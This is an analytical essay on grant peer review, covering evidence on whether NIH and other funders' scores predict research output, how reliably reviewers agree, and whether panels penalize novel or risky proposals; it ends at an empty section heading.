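According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), its extra stimulus money went to R01 applications between the 15.1 and 25.0 percentiles that could make significant advances with a two-year grant. Early-stage investigators could qualify with scores up to 35. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 new grants that the institute funded only because of the stimulus with 458 that had met its normal payline in the same year.

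The stimulus grants were smaller and shorter than the payline grants, with medians of $1.03 million and 3.0 years compared with $1.87 million and 4.9 years. By May 2014, the stimulus grants had produced 996 publications, about 6 per grant, and the payline grants had produced 3,895, or 8.5 per grant. Danthi and colleagues adjusted citations for subject, article type and year, then divided each grant's total by its cost to allow for the difference in funding. The median was 2.15 adjusted citations per million dollars for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the payline grants. The p-value was 0.61, so chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

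This is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good, because grants within each group varied so much. The middle half of the stimulus grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68 per million dollars, and that of the payline grants from 0.75 to 4.10. Given this variation and only 165 grants in the smaller group, the result is consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 20% in favour of the payline grants to about 40% in favour of the stimulus grants. If the two groups' average scores were 12 points apart, Li and Agha's estimate would predict about 17% fewer citations for the stimulus grants. Danthi and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of that size.

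Dividing citations by cost may also have made the stimulus grants look better than they were. If a laboratory's first million dollars produces more citations than its second, small grants will look more efficient regardless of their review scores. The stimulus grants were also not chosen at random, since NHLBI stated that it weighed scientific merit, its own programme priorities and the applicant's career stage in all its funding decisions.

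Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, found the opposite in a much larger comparison covering all of NIH. They matched 2,790 stimulus projects with 9,866 regular ones that had answered the same calls for proposals, and measured each project by the citations of its most-cited paper. The stimulus projects scored 9.9% lower on this measure, and 13.8% lower per dollar. Most of the gap came from R01 grants. Stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% of the sample, but no more likely to publish nothing. This resembles Li and Agha's finding that better scores go with a larger number of highly cited papers, but not with a smaller number of rarely cited ones.

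The stimulus projects tended to start later, so their papers had less time to be cited. When Park and colleagues compared only projects that began between May and September 2009, the citation gap was as large as before or larger, at 14% to 19%.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Danthi and colleagues' data are consistent with a true deficit of about 14% per dollar, which Park and colleagues had enough projects to detect. The measures also differ, since one counts all of a grant's citations and the other only those of its best paper. Park and colleagues' NIH-wide result deserves more weight, and it suggests a modest advantage for the proposals that NIH chose first.

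That advantage almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for features such as team size, the investigators' recent grants and their institution's funding. This might mean that NIH was mostly choosing applicants with strong records and large teams, in which case the scores would add little value. But Park and colleagues measured team size by counting the authors on the papers each project produced. A successful project publishes more papers and so tends to list more authors, which means that controlling for team size removes some of the success the comparison was meant to measure.

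Gowder describes a third comparison, of NIH grants to small businesses. The 479 regular awards did about as well as the 19 stimulus awards, or slightly better, but 19 awards are too few to support a conclusion.

All of these comparisons cover proposals that reviewers rated fairly highly, so they can't show what would happen to a proposal at the 45th percentile, let alone one that a panel never discussed. The test Lindner and Nakamura have in mind would pick proposals at random from the whole range, fund them without changes, and judge the results by something better than citations alone.

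Even a partial version would be informative. By Li and Agha's estimate, projects at the 45th percentile would draw about 47% fewer citations than projects at the 5th. NIH already has thousands of well-scored grants for comparison. If citations varied as much among the lower-scored projects as among funded grants, funding about 100 randomly chosen proposals near the 45th percentile would give NIH roughly an 80% chance of detecting that gap. At $1.87 million each, they would cost almost $190 million.

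### Following the applicants instead of the projects

Applicants usually keep working after a rejection, even though the rejected project may never be carried out. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, by the economists Jacob and Lefgren, used all applications for R01s and postdoctoral fellowships at NIH from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. It estimated that winning an R01 led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase. This small effect suggests that many rejected applicants found other money or kept publishing without it.

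Because rejected proposals are seldom carried out, researchers can instead compare the later careers of funded and rejected applicants, but this judges the applicants rather than their proposals. A scientist whose proposal deserved rejection may do excellent work on something else, and the grant itself may alter the winner's career.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) describes a study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands. Those who scored just above the funding threshold accumulated more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it. Sociologists call this pattern, in which early success brings further success, the Matthew effect.

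*Early-career setback* reported that, among researchers who narrowly missed an early grant, those who later applied again had written more highly cited work in the meantime than those who had narrowly won. One interpretation was that rejection had made them better scientists.

Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders. Three of the funders are Canadian, and the others are the Austrian Science Fund, the Luxembourg National Research Fund and the Wellcome Trust in the UK. The funders matched 96% of their applicants to a database of publications. Traag and colleagues then compared applicants' citation rates in the years before the first decision, after it, and between an early-career application and a later one. An applicant's citation rate is the average citations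 of their papers relative to other papers from the same field and year.

Across all six funders combined, funded applicants had higher citation rates than rejected ones in every period, including the years before the decision. The panels' choices agreed with the applicants' existing records, and this comparison cannot show whether the panels' judgments added any information beyond those records.

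The funders also differed. At Wellcome and the Austrian fund, early-career applicants who won grants had lower prior citation rates, on average, than those who were rejected, so those panels were evidently not just rewarding citations. It is hard to tell whether they used a better criterion, because the grant itself could also explain any later success.

Traag and colleagues compared applicants close to the funding line to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant. Most of the programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated where the line fell and took the five funded and five unfunded applications nearest to it. The two groups, 1,699 applicants in all, had similar citation rates before the decision, and also afterwards when the comparison included everyone. Near the line, neither the grant nor the panel's preference made a visible difference to citations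 per paper. A grant could still have led to more papers, which citations per paper would not measure.

Traag and colleagues found the gap reported in *Early-career setback* only when they limited the comparison to people who applied again five years later. Between the two applications, the rejected applicants near the funding line had a citation rate of 6.35, compared with 3.90 for the funded applicants near the line.

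Selection could produce such a gap even if rejection changed nobody. Suppose four funded researchers have citation rates of 2, 4, 6 and 8, four rejected researchers have the same rates, and two from each group apply again. The funded researchers reapply regardless of how their work is going, so the two who return will average about 5. The rejected researchers reapply only if their work is going well, so the two who return are those with rates of 6 and 8, an average of 7. Among returning applicants, the rejected researchers will therefore have a citation rate about 2 points higher.

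*Early-career setback* tried to address this danger by removing the least-cited funded applicants until both groups had reapplied at the same rate. In the example, this would change nothing, because half of each group already reapplied. Traag and colleagues used the same method and still found a gap, though a somewhat smaller one. They argue, for the same reason, that the method cannot rule out selection.

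Rejected applicants were less likely than funded ones to apply again. For applicants whose quality Traag and colleagues' statistical model inferred to be average, the chance of applying again within five years was 29% after a rejection and 36% after a grant. This difference explains most of the Matthew effect in their data, meaning the tendency for earlier funding to lead to later funding. Overall, 26% of funded early-career applicants later won a further grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of rejected applicants who later won one. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Earlier funding made people more likely to apply again, but it did not reliably improve their review scores.

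Several other results suggest selection rather than a benefit from rejection. Among the returning applicants near the line, the rejected group already had a higher citation rate before the first decision (4.79 against 4.24), although that difference could be chance. When Traag and colleagues allowed ten years between applications instead of five, the gap disappeared at every funder. A reviewer of the paper for *eLife* pointed out that the gap found with the five-year limit seemed to come from the Austrian funder alone.

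Another reviewer noted that many early-career awards require the winner to start a new line of research, and that papers on a new subject may take longer to attract citations. Funded researchers might then fall behind for a few years and catch up later, which would also fit the finding of no gap at ten years.

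## How often do reviewers agree, and how far does disagreement limit prediction?

Three reviewers might give a proposal an average score of 2 when three equally qualified colleagues would have given it a 5. The project's results do not depend on which three the funder asked, so the two scores cannot both be good forecasts. If such differences are common, scores will predict poorly even when every reviewer is competent.

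### Reliability sets a ceiling

In the simplest model, a reviewer's score is the average that all qualified reviewers would give the proposal, plus an error that depends on who read it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in that average between proposals. If reviewers' errors are independent, reliability also equals the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals.

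The errors spread the scores out without carrying any information about the project's results, so they dilute the correlation between scores and results. Errors in the outcome measure do the same, for example when an important paper goes uncited because it appeared in an obscure journal. The attenuation formula accounts for both:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcome)

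The true correlation between scores and outcomes is what their correlation would be if both were measured without error. It cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, even if the outcome is measured perfectly.

Funders can raise reliability by averaging several reviewers, whose errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers, where r₁ is the reliability of one:

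r_k = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers of 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils, which is a realistic value for r₁. With three reviewers, the formula gives a reliability of (3 × 0.24) / (1 + 2 × 0.24) = 0.49.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with a perfectly measured outcome |
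|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

If the outcome measure had a reliability of only 0.5, the ceiling for three reviewers would fall from 0.70 to 0.49.

### What happens when other people read the proposals

In an experiment published in 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers score 150 proposals that NSF had already funded or rejected. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of NSF's decisions. NSF had funded about half of the proposals, so choosing at random would have reversed about half of the decisions. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, puts the correlation between the original and new average scores at 0.60 to 0.66.

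Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, measured the role of chance in Australian health research funding by repeatedly redrawing at random which of the panel members' scores counted. According to Wang, 59% of the 620 funded grants would have lost in some draws, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every draw. The 59% includes grants that lost in only a few draws, so it does not mean that most winners owed their funding to luck. But the redraws used scores from people who had sat on the same panel, and a completely different panel might have disagreed more.

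A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

Unusually harsh or lenient reviewers caused little of the disagreement in Norway. The researchers measured how far each score lay from the average for its application, and found that stable differences between reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in that distance. Adjusting for each reviewer's usual harshness would have reduced the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular application, or on how a particular reviewer responded to it, so funders cannot expect much from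 correcting or replacing a few outlying reviewers. The study cites a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. In a simulated NIH review, 43 reviewers rated 25 real applications, and the estimated reliability was zero. The team concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

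Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, asked 412 scientists to review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that NIH would need 12 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed even less in their written critiques. The researchers counted how often critiques used certain types of words, such as praise or negations, and estimated that it would take at least 86 reviewers for these counts to reach 0.5.

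### Why the estimates run from zero to above 0.6

Some of the spread comes from confusing the reliability of one reviewer's rating with that of an average rating. For example, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives NSF's figures of 0.18 to 0.37 as reliabilities for averaged ratings, but they are for single reviewers. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) collected earlier estimates of both kinds and added new ones from NIH and from AIBS, the organisation whose panels Gallo and colleagues studied. The table combines these estimates with the Norwegian results and those of Forscher and colleagues, whose single-reviewer figure is calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

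| Funder or reviewing body | Proposals | Range of quality | One reviewer | Average (number of reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBS | 72 | All | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| NIH | 2,076 | All | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| NSF | 150 | All | 0.18 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.68 (about 4) |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | All | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 (3.5 to 4.7) |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | All | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) |
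| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.44 to 0.46 (about 4) |
| NIH, simulated review | 48 | Half funded at once, half only after revision | 0.08 | 0.20 (3) |
| NIH, simulated review | 25 | About the top 18% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Estimates of reviewer agreement are lowest in studies that lacked weak proposals. This is range restriction again, here lowering the correlation between two reviewers rather than between scores and citations. The remaining proposals differ less in quality, but reviewers disagree about each one as much as before. For example, all 25 applications in the study by Pier and colleagues came from projects that NIH eventually funded, although some were early versions it had turned down.

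Erosheva and colleagues showed how much excluding weaker applications can lower estimates of reliability. Using real NIH scores, they ranked the 2,076 applications by average score and recalculated reliability for only the best ones. The estimate was exactly zero whenever they kept less than the top 69%. They noted that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, standard methods can give an estimate of zero when the true value is somewhat higher.

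But their demonstration exaggerates the effect, because they used the same scores to select applications and to compare them. For example, if we kept only applications whose two reviewers' scores added up to 6, a 2 would always come with a 4, and the reviewers would seem to contradict each other even if they broadly agreed across all applications. The two simulated reviews did not have this problem, because new reviewers scored the proposals.

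A rough calculation suggests that range restriction explains only part of the difference. It assumes that one reviewer has a reliability of 0.34 across all applications, that NIH keeps the 18% with the best average scores from three reviewers, and that quality and reviewer errors follow bell curves. About half of the real variation in quality would then remain, and a new reviewer of the selected applications should still have a reliability of about 0.2. That is higher than the 0.08 implied by Forscher and colleagues' results and the 0.14 at the upper end of the 2018 study's 95% confidence interval.

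The rest of the gap may come from how the simulations differed from real review. In both simulations, the organisers replaced the applicants' names, so reviewers had less chance to agree because of an applicant's reputation. The estimate from real NIH scores may also be too high, because Erosheva and colleagues did not adjust for differences between panels. If one panel is stricter than another, its members will all give worse scores, which looks like agreement about the proposals.

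Even small disagreements between reviewers can change the ranking when a funder's scores cluster tightly, as they did at the Foundation Dam. Of the four Norwegian funders, it had the smallest average disagreement, 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but also the lowest single-review reliability, 0.18. Clustering may also help explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of a European Union fellowship programme. The paper suggests that this was partly because most of the proposals were strong and received high scores.

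Studies differ on what counts as good reliability. Erosheva and colleagues call an averaged reliability of 0.61 good, following a scale on which good starts at 0.6. *Why do reviewers disagree?* uses a threshold of 0.75, so 0.61 would not count as good.

The practical effect of the 0.61 figure depends on how much money is available. If NIH funded the best 13% of applications using the average of three reviewers, a second set of three would reject more than half of the funded applications, again assuming bell curves. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran a similar experiment in 2014 and 2021, with two committees judging the same papers. According to Arbuzov, each time one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

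Reviewers agree more often on which proposals to reject than on which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* set a hypothetical funding line at 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. This contrast is partly due to the position of the line. Two reviewers who score an application at 3 and 4 both reject it, while two who score another at 1.8 and 2.1 disagree about funding it, although their scores are closer. A funder with little money has to make most of its hard decisions among the best applications, where reviewers agree least.

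### What panel discussion adds

Most of these estimates use scores that reviewers gave independently, whereas many funders decide only after a panel has met. Discussion could correct misunderstandings and let specialists inform the other members. It could also lead members to follow whoever speaks first or most confidently, so that they agree more without judging any better. Researchers can separate these effects only by giving the same proposals to more than one panel.

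In Finland in 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which scored the same 65 applications for health research funding. According to Wang, the two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before discussion.

*Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) reports on four filmed, simulated NIH panels in which a total of 42 reviewers assessed 25 applications. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final scores, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

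In one case, two panels gave the same application an average starting score of 3.0. In the first panel, the three assigned reviewers had settled on a 4 after discussion when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious concerns. All three changed their scores to 5, and the panel's final score was 50. The second panel's final score was 30. The researchers counted 71 exchanges in which panel members justified or challenged scores, and suggest that each panel developed its own idea of what the scores meant.

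The evidence that discussion makes panels diverge is weak. Only 12 applications were discussed by at least two panels, and the widening gap between panels' scores was borderline significant (p = 0.051). There is better evidence that discussion doesn't make panels more consistent with each other, since the Finnish study, which had more applications, also suggests this. Discussion can still change who gets funded. Wang reports that a study of a large set of panels found that discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often downwards than upwards.

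Under the Spearman-Brown formula, eighteen independent reviewers with a reliability of 0.24 each would have a combined reliability of 0.85. The formula would overstate the reliability of eighteen panel members who vote after hearing the same three reviewers, because they add much less information than eighteen separate readings. In the UK data, the correlation between panel members' scores was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for outside reviewers, but the panel members had seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

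### When reviewers see different merits

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as error. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues that reviewers often differ systematically because they emphasise different aspects of a proposal. In *peer review agreement*, Hill summarises Lee's related argument that such differences can be legitimate. Hill concludes that turning assessments into numbers too early loses information, and that reviewers need room to discuss their differences.

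The objection can be correct in principle. Suppose a project's success depends equally on its method and its importance, and that the two are unrelated. One reviewer judges only the method and the other only the importance, both perfectly. Their scores are uncorrelated, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of zero, even though that average predicts success perfectly. If both judged only the method, they would agree completely, but their average would correlate only 0.71 with success.

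The ceiling still applies to the panel's overall score. If a funder always picks one expert on methods and one on importance, another pair chosen the same way will give the same average, so the panel's reliability is high. If it picks reviewers without considering what they look for, some proposals will get two methods experts and others none, and the score will again depend on which reviewers were picked.

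Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers mostly disagree even when they score one criterion at a time, which suggests that different priorities explain only part of the disagreement. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 took at least 10 reviewers on every criterion except the quality of the investigator, and 17 to 21 on a proposal's significance. Reviewers could mean different things by significance, and the finding that Norwegian specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers fits the idea that experts see real issues on which informed people differ. But if disagreement usually reflected complementary insights, we would expect panels to reach more similar conclusions after their members shared them, and neither study of repeated panels found this. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* also found no sign, among 227 funded grants, that disagreement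 identifies promising projects.

### How much prediction is lost

Across all applicants, the correlation between NIH scores and citations is plausibly about 0.2. If those scores have a reliability of 0.61, removing all disagreement would raise the correlation to 0.2 ÷ √0.61, or about 0.26. Disagreement therefore explains little of the gap between the scores and a perfect forecast. Much of the gap must come from events no reviewer could foresee, the flaws of citations as a measure, and mistakes that reviewers share.

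Disagreement matters more among funded grants, where the correlation was about 0.09. If scores in that narrow range have a reliability of 0.2, as Forscher and colleagues' estimate suggests, perfect agreement would roughly double the correlation to 0.2, which would still be a weak predictor for any single grant.

Funders could also raise agreement without improving prediction. Forscher and colleagues found that their reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. They warn that such shortcuts are reliable but not necessarily valid. Larger panels do not solve this problem, because averaging removes only the errors that reviewers do not share. In Arbuzov's model, averaging the scores of twelve similarly trained reviewers whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes most of the random error, but it reduces bias only about as much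 as averaging the scores of 1.1 independent reviewers would. If reviewers share a distaste for unfamiliar ideas, a larger panel will mark such ideas down more consistently.

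## Do reviewers mark down novel or risky proposals?

Many scientists believe that reviewers prefer safe, familiar projects. This is hard to check because a low score for an unusual proposal may simply mean that the proposal is weak, and nobody can observe its true quality.

### An experiment at a medical school

The cleanest test is an experiment that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran inside a real grant competition at a US medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Researchers submitted 150 proposals on an endocrine disease, each describing a hypothesis and an approach in about six pages. The 142 reviewers, all accomplished researchers at the school, each read 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviews. They worked alone, without knowing the applicants' names, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 (best).

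Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the percentage of its pairs of subject terms that no earlier paper had combined. A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research papers. The researchers then checked every pair of terms against PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 66 pairs. If 6 of those pairs were new, its novelty would be 9%. The researchers ranked the proposals from least to most novel.

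They also measured intellectual distance, which is how little a proposal's MeSH terms overlap with those of the reviewer's publications. Unlike novelty, this distance can vary among reviewers of the same proposal. Because reviewers were assigned randomly, differences between the scores that near and distant reviewers gave the same proposal must come from the reviewers.

Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did (0.86 to 1.10 points, depending on the controls). If rivalry were the cause, reviewers should be hardest on proposals that are both close to their own work and novel, but Boudreau and colleagues found no such pattern. Scores rose steadily with distance, with no sudden drop for the closest work, and the reviewer's seniority and gender made no difference. The distant reviewers were not simply guessing, since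 their scores were no more scattered than those of closer reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that specialists notice more faults. For example, a non-specialist can see why a cure would matter but may not see that the proposed experiment won't work.

Real panels may behave differently. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study of NIH by Danielle Li, a co-author of the *Science* study. Li found that proposals citing panel members' work were more likely to win funding. The panels' decisions on those proposals also tracked a citation-based measure of quality more closely, so panel members seem to have both favored work close to their own and been better informed about it. NIH panels know who the applicants are, which may explain why they favored such work.

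Boudreau and colleagues also ranked the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, which moved the average proposal 31.8 places out of 150 from its rank by average score. Most of this shift, which they call staggering, is probably noise from relying on one reviewer. If one reviewer's score has a reliability between 0.2 and 0.25 and scores follow bell curves, ranking by a single reviewer picked without regard to expertise would move the average proposal about 33 places.

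The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues had to compare different proposals and control for the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and proposal features such as length and number of references. With these controls, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones, a gap as large as the standard deviation of all scores.

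That estimate rests on 689 reviewer-proposal pairs, or only about 49 proposals at roughly 14 reviewers each, because the researchers had the control variables only for some applicants from the host university. Without any controls, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls reveal a penalty that other features of the novel proposals had masked, and they note that adding still more controls did not weaken it. They may be right, but the tenfold difference between the estimates with and without controls is a reason for some caution.

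*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, put the penalty at 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty, or about 7 places out of 150. The published 2016 version gives the penalty in points rather than percentile rank, and its main estimate works out at about 0.8 points per standard deviation. Scores fell uniformly as novelty rose in the earlier version, but in the published one they rose at first and then fell, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty.

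### Applicants with novel track records

Except in experiments, researchers can seldom read the proposals, so they have looked at applicants' earlier papers instead. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) studied all 255 applications made from 2008 to 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative breakthrough research. They classed a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, the scientist had published a paper citing two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. To exclude meaningless combinations, they also required at least twenty later papers to cite the same pair.

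After controls, applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to win. Based on the published percentages, novel scientists led only about 35 applications and won about 10 of them (29%), compared with a 47% success rate for the other 220. With so few applications from novel scientists, a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably.

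In the raw grades, novel scientists made up 24% of the average team with the lowest grade and 22% of the average team with the highest, but only 11% to 13% of the average team graded from 3 to 5. Novel teams therefore seem to have drawn grades at both extremes rather than uniformly low ones, although the regression, which holds other features of the teams constant, shows that their grades were lower on average.

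Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied a much larger sample of about 8,700 applications made from 2007 to 2013 to the ERC, the European funder whose founding mission was to support "high risk/high gain" research. About one applicant in seven had recently published a paper among the most novel 1% in its field, again judged by new combinations of cited journals.

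In the raw data, applicants with highly novel papers were funded about as often as other applicants. But they were also more likely to have highly cited papers, which ERC panels strongly favoured. Once Veugelers and colleagues controlled for this and other differences, such as number of publications, applicants with highly novel papers were less likely to be funded. For an applicant who would otherwise have a 10% chance, their estimate implies a chance of about 7%. A paper among the most cited 1% would instead raise the chance to about 20%. Applicants with both kinds of paper did better than average, but worse than those who had highly cited papers and no highly novel ones.

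Veugelers and colleagues suspected that overloaded panels were taking shortcuts. At the first step, a panel of 12 to 16 members judges 100 to 200 applications, and members may look up citation counts, which put novel work at a disadvantage because it tends to gather citations slowly. If panels were taking such shortcuts, the penalty for novelty should be larger at the first step than at the second, when reviewers read the full proposal. It was slightly larger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

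The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that the penalty was greater for applicants at less prestigious host institutions. Like the working paper, it reports a greater penalty for early-career applicants. In the working paper's main model, however, the difference between early-career and established applicants could be due to chance.

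Both the Swiss and the ERC studies measure the applicant's record, not the proposal. A scientist who published a highly novel paper three years ago may now propose something conventional, or vice versa. Veugelers and colleagues had neither the proposals nor the reviewers' scores. A defender of the panels could fairly say that they were judging proposals, and that nobody has shown they rejected the novel ones. Veugelers and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that past work probably reflects a researcher's taste for novel projects and that panels weigh the record anyway.

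Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) studied more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that those spanning more distant fields were less likely to be funded. Interdisciplinary work is often novel, but it can also fail to impress a panel because no member knows the whole subject.

### Risky grants at renewal

The working paper on the ERC used novelty as a stand-in for risk, which is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. The published version uses the term "novelty" instead. The change matters because a project can have one without the other. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, a highly novel idea that contradicted decades of medical opinion. But the test was straightforward, and Marshall drank the bacteria himself. The laboratories that raced to make human insulin with recombinant DNA in the late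 1970s were using a basic technique that already existed, but they risked failing at difficult laboratory work or finishing second.

These examples come from *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), which measured risk and novelty separately, using 103,164 cycles of funding for R01 and equivalent NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. When a cycle ends, the investigator can apply to renew the grant by competing before a panel again. NIH renewed 45.2% of the grants in the sample.

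They had no access to proposals either, so they used four measures to infer risk from the papers each grant produced. The table shows how many percentage points the renewal rates for the safest and riskiest tenths of grants were above or below the rate for the grants in between. The comparisons control for the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding, and for the institution, panel and year.

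| Measure of risk | What makes a grant count as risky | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Wide gap between its most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing the paper's own references | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Pairs of MeSH terms that the investigator had not used in the past five years | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
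| Standing out | Pairs of MeSH terms that other grants from the same panel, institute and year did not use | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

By every measure of risk, NIH renewed the riskiest grants less often than the safest. This pattern held across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over time. When risk is measured by disruption, though, most of the gap comes from the high renewal rate of the safest grants, and NIH renewed the most disruptive grants more often than those just below them.

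Azoulay and Greenblatt describe these figures as correlations, not proof that risk caused the lower renewal rates. Some grants may also go unrenewed because the investigator never applied. They argue that most investigators do apply, since the success rate among renewal applications in 2015 (34.5%) was close to the share of grants in their sample that NIH renewed that year (35.9%). Still, investigators who have moved to a new subject might apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one. That would lower the renewal rate for grants that pivoted even if reviewers did not penalize them, but it is a less natural explanation for the lower rate among grants with extreme outcomes.

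The sample may also understate the problem. It includes only funded projects, so it probably excludes the proposals that worried panels most. Projects that failed to produce any papers are missing too.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that more novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the disadvantage for risky grants. They measured novelty as the share of a grant's MeSH term pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. Accounting for novelty hardly changed the penalties for risk.

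### When novelty helps

This result rules out any simple claim that reviewers mark down novelty. It does not directly contradict the medical school experiment, because the two studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had published before, while Azoulay and Greenblatt counted combinations that were at most three years old, so a laboratory that joined a fashionable new field would score well on their measure. Reviewers might welcome a topic that is new and already popular but doubt one that nobody else has tried. Azoulay and Greenblatt's novelty result held when they counted only combinations from the past year, but even those had already appeared in at least one published paper.

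The studies also covered projects at different stages. The medical school's reviewers judged hypotheses alone, whereas investigators seeking renewal can show several years of results.

Journal reviewers judge research after the results are in. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied the review files of more than 20,000 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and almost 7,000 submitted to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as more novel if it cited combinations of journals that earlier papers had rarely cited together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

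Editors seem to have been responsible for much of this. They sent the most novel manuscripts out for review more often, by 14.5 percentage points at *Cell*. Outside reviewers showed no strong preference for or against novelty across all the journals, though those at the physics journals somewhat favored it. When reviewers liked manuscripts equally, editors accepted the novel ones more often.

Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how conventional most of a manuscript's references were. The acceptance rate for the most conventional fifth was 19.9 percentage points higher than for the least conventional fifth, a much larger gap than the one for novelty. A manuscript can score high on both measures if most of its reference combinations are familiar and a few are unusual. This resembles the medical school result, in which scores rose with a little novelty and fell with a lot.

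Reviewers may treat novel papers more favourably than novel proposals because papers report finished results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Gross and Bergstrom's theory that evaluators can favour surprising ideas when authors have evidence to persuade them. Sceptical reviewers can examine the data in a paper, but not the data a proposal has yet to produce. The renewal results are also consistent with this explanation. The Swiss and ERC results are less consistent with it, since those applicants had already published their novel work and still did worse.

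### Why reviewers might hold back

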